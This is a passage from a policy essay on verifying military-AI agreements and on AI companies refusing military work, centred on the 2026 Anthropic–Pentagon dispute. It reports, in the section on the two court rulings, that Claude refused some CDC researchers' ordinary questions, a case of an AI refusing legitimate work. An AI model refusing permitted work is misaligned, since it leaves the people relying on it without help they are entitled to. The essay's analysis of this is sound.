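Some agreements need little verification because each side benefits from keeping them. Rivals could tell each other before they hold large exercises with autonomous weapons or send a new type to a disputed area. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. A false notice would have been easy to detect and would only have increased the danger of a mistaken response.

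Notices help only if they reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway had told Russia it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they realised the mistake. An AI warning system would need the same information within seconds, in a form it could use.

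A hotline could help to explain a malfunction, which is the main purpose of the incident agreement Horowitz proposed and the channel Xiao suggested. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But the other side may not answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Two automated systems might also exchange fire before officials had time to talk.

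Governments cannot rely on each other to report accidents honestly. Harack and colleagues recall that the Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl disaster secret in 1986. An international convention adopted that year required states to report nuclear accidents that might affect their neighbours, but let each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. States would probably demand the same exception for military AI, where many of the most dangerous accidents would happen.

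Shared testing standards would be more likely to slow a programme down. Two rivals might agree, for example, that an automated air defence system must correctly identify civilian airliners under jamming before it enters service. They could publish the test method but keep the results secret, because these would reveal weaknesses, and withhold some of the test material so that developers could not tune a system to pass. Neither government could then be sure that the other had run the tests, but this matters less than it would for a ban, because a state that cheated would mainly be risking its own aircraft and soldiers. The main threat to such a standard is a government in a hurry, like the one Hegseth's memorandum describes.

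### The cost and time of building a system

Verification can weaken a country's security even if nobody cheats. Inspectors may steal model designs, map a data centre's defences, or learn how much computing power the country could use in a war. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from secret military sites, so that foreign inspectors could visit the facilities without seeing the sites. They also suggest research into data centres housed in sealed containers, which inspectors could check before the army moved them to a secret location. The inspectors would then need another way to know that nobody had opened the containers.

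Network taps and analogue sensors might protect secrets better than human inspectors, but a tap on a military network could give hackers a way in. A device that can stop forbidden computing could also shut down a country's defences in a crisis. Verification devices that cannot switch machines off would be safer for the inspected country and would still let other countries respond to cheating.

In 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years of intense work. These estimates assume strong political support, which does not yet exist. They also look somewhat optimistic, because in the 2026 work detectors still missed some kinds of disguised training and the device for monitoring network cables existed only on paper. Baker and colleagues warned that cheats could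 probably get round the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress, and recommended that independent teams try to break those layers first. Nothing in the published research suggests that a comparable system for small autonomous weapons is only a few years away.

Speed of detection matters as much as accuracy because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can hold back only if each soon sees when the other stops doing so. A monthly inspection may be enough for a large training run that lasts months, but it would be far too slow for a software update that reaches thousands of drones overnight.

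### What an agreement could do in the meantime

States could begin with limits they can check through their own intelligence-gathering, such as a ceiling on large uncrewed warships. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ceiling needs less monitoring than a total ban if cheating would make less difference under the ceiling. A few undeclared ships matter little when each side may have a hundred, but they could be decisive when the other side has none. A generous ceiling would not slow a build-up until one side wanted to exceed it.

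Governments could also declare their largest AI data centres and let foreign engineers test sensors at a few civilian ones. These steps would show whether the methods work against people who try to defeat them. They would not restrain any army, but a failure would do little harm. Armed forces could meanwhile start keeping strike logs for their own investigations, so that the records would already exist if they later agreed to show some of them to others.

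An agreement to limit autonomy in small weapons would have to rely for some time on reputation, occasional leaks and the threat of retaliation. States could reasonably accept such an agreement if cheating would gain little, as with a ban on weapons that nobody can switch off. They would take a much bigger risk by giving up autonomous drones that could decide a battle.

According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty after domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between enemies. Such an opening could close before anyone had time to design and test a verification system from scratch. If governments tested the equipment now, then when the opportunity came they could offer each other a way to verify compliance as well as a promise.

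## What happens when AI companies refuse military work

A company can refuse to supply an army without waiting for a treaty or an inspector. The few large AI companies that have refused military work rejected only one contract or certain uses. In each case, the army found another supplier or kept using the product.

### Google and Project Maven

Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven in 2017, supplying software that helped analysts recognise objects in drone video. Most of its employees learned of the work in March 2018, when the website Gizmodo reported it. Several thousand signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned.

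In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. It also published AI principles, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the employees had asked for, because Google said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

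The government did not punish Google and had about nine months to find a replacement. Palantir took over much of the work and later built the Maven Smart System, now the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. There is no public evidence that Maven stopped or slowed in the meantime.

The pledge had some effect on Google itself. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Microsoft and Amazon kept bidding. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge, citing global competition for leadership in AI. By the end of that year its Gemini model was available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff.

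### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much better documented, because it went to court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

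These limits existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not change the model or switch it off after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models might remove the objection about reliability, but they would make the one about surveillance more serious.

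Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, thought Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. He said its leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could phone the company to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer under attack would have no time to call a supplier.

### The government's penalties

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since together they treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

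Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to the armed forces. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic told the court that the penalties could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Even if these estimates are too high, the company stood to lose far more than the $200 million agreement was worth, whereas Google lost little more than a contract in 2018.

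### Two courts disagree

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a war, but later conceded that the company had no access to the model after delivery. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal. She barred the government from enforcing the penalties challenged in her court, but stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

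A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The law Lin considered concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers "any person" who might manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm, because how it trains a model might limit what the armed forces can do with it. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

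The majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had allegedly objected to a military operation. Both look less serious in Lin's account. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it imposed any penalty, that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

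The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin attributed the government's action to Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court attributed it to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. The second explanation is more discouraging for other suppliers, because a company that refused quietly could face the same penalty. In its critical analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the reasoning would also cover a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

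In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's order still blocks the wider boycott.

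### Who replaced Claude, and how long it took

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It published part of the contract, which allowed all lawful uses but barred the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

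The weapons clause probably adds little, because it depends on Pentagon rules that don't ban any autonomous weapon outright. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

Google and xAI also signed contracts with the Pentagon. Hegseth's January memorandum had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, so both companies presumably accepted that wording.

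Replacing Claude took longer than the government had planned. In September Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But former officials and contractors, most of them unnamed, told the BBC that Claude was still part of Maven and that the military had used it in operations against Iran as late as the end of September (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Michael had reason to play down the difficulty of replacing Claude, which some of the contractors may have had reason to exaggerate.

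The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order and more than a month past his deadline. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools were not "just plug and play".

Replacing Claude took seven months, but that doesn't mean any military programme was delayed that long. The armed forces kept using Claude until they had alternatives, including during the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. There is also no public evidence that the Pentagon had an autonomous weapon or a surveillance programme waiting for Claude.

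### Refusals that involve other armies

The best comparable case involves the Israeli army. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services. By then, according to *The Guardian*, the unit had moved the data and was planning to use Amazon instead. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

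Chinese companies have also announced limits, but these have been hard to enforce. The drone maker DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, saying it did not want its products used in combat. Both armies went on using its drones in large numbers, because volunteers and dealers bought them in other countries. In October 2022 the Chinese robot maker Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in pledging not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. In 2024 Chinese soldiers at an exercise in Cambodia displayed a robot dog carrying a rifle that closely resembled one of Unitree's robots. Unitree has said it does not sell to the military.

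DJI and Unitree refused to take part in wars or to arm their products. But no Chinese AI company is known to have publicly rejected a demand from the Chinese armed forces, the way Anthropic rejected Hegseth's. Chinese law makes such a refusal much riskier than in the United States, and the company would have little hope of winning in court. A private refusal might never become known.

A company can't withhold a model from an army once anyone can download it. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and so do some American companies. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version of Meta's Llama model for military use, although Meta's licence prohibited this. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it.

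### When a refusal makes a difference

| Company | What it refused | What the customer did | Known delay to a military programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | To renew its Maven contract | Turned to Palantir and others | None |
| DJI, 2022 | Sales in Russia and Ukraine | Bought its drones elsewhere | None |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Some services to an Israeli intelligence unit | Moved its data, reportedly planning to use Amazon | None |
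| Anthropic, 2026 | Two uses of Claude | Turned to OpenAI, xAI and Google | None, though replacing Claude took seven months |

A refusal slows a programme only if the army cannot easily replace the supplier. Several companies could recognise objects in drone video by 2018, and Claude had at least three close competitors in 2026. Michael said that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was defending his own decision, but even if Claude was somewhat better than its competitors, they were evidently good enough to replace it.

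Anthropic's Mythos model was harder to replace. The company announced it in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity, while the government was still fighting the company in court. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos that month, and White House officials held friendly talks with Amodei about it. A company with a unique product therefore has more bargaining power, but it is also the company a government would have most reason to coerce under the Defense Production Act.

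Several companies could refuse the same use together, which would make them harder to replace. But each would be tempted to drop its refusal to win the contract, as OpenAI's quick agreement suggests. The Pentagon could also run a downloadable model, which no company can withdraw.

Refusals have had more effect on contract terms. Google's employees won a pledge that lasted more than six years. OpenAI might not have added its wording on domestic surveillance without the dispute over Anthropic's terms. But Google could drop its pledge at any time, and the Pentagon's general policy is now to accept no such limits from suppliers.

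The dispute also raised costs, many of them for companies that hadn't refused any military work. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors had lost contracts and were having to rebuild products that used Claude. The Pentagon had to spend months moving its systems, but this may weaken later refusals. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, and the department now uses several, so it should be able to switch much faster if another company refuses a particular use.

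Anthropic's refusal also started a debate in the courts and the press. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, as did a group of former military leaders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The debate has not yet led to a law limiting autonomous weapons or AI surveillance.

American security seems to have suffered little so far, because Anthropic never withdrew Claude and repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A sudden withdrawal in wartime would have been more dangerous. Refusals by American companies do not restrain Chinese ones, so any military disadvantage would fall on the United States alone.

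### Who should decide

Trump and Hegseth argued that decisions about war belong to the elected president and the officials he appoints, not to technology executives. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. A company's limits might also be mistaken or self-interested, and soldiers would suffer the consequences. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a company that supplies an essential system and keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

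Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company offered a product with stated limits and did not try to control the armed forces, since the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Anthropic also knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, and manufacturers are normally expected to say when they believe a product is unsafe for some purpose. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance. The company argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

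The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations. It is weaker against limits that both sides agree on in advance, because the government can reject them before it depends on the product. It does not justify punishing a company that declines to sell, since an elected government can accept the refusal and still make every military decision itself.

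"All lawful uses" also leaves much to the executive, because Congress has passed few laws on military AI. Pentagon officials can change their policy on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress. Congress could settle the two disputed questions by passing a law, which would have more democratic authority than a company's terms or a defence secretary's memorandum.

### Slowing frontier models

Some of the same companies have also called for slower development of the most capable models. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same, but Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

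On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic signed four days after losing in the appeals court. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. These measures could make the companies more careful, but they do not limit what armed forces may do with existing models.

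Slowing the training of new models would have little immediate effect on military use. An army's existing copies of a model would keep working. Many military users also get much less out of current models than they could. One official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where he could not build agents or connect the AI to his email. The Pentagon could remove such obstacles without any new model.

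A pause might even help armed forces catch up. Michael complained that the leading model changes every month or so, so engineers must keep testing and installing replacements. If progress stopped for a year, they could spend that time putting one model into more systems. Testers would also have longer to check that model, so the systems might be safer as well as more common.

The effect would be greater where the newest capabilities matter most. In cyber operations, a model that can find flaws its predecessor missed may be useful as soon as it is available. If companies released fewer models, Hegseth's plan to put new ones into service within 30 days would also bring fewer of them to the military. The effect on autonomous drones would be slight, since they mostly run small models.

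Evaluators inside AI companies could check how a model was trained and tested, but they would see no more of its military use than the company did. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Slowing military use as well as training would require limits in the companies' supply contracts or a law that applied to the armed forces.
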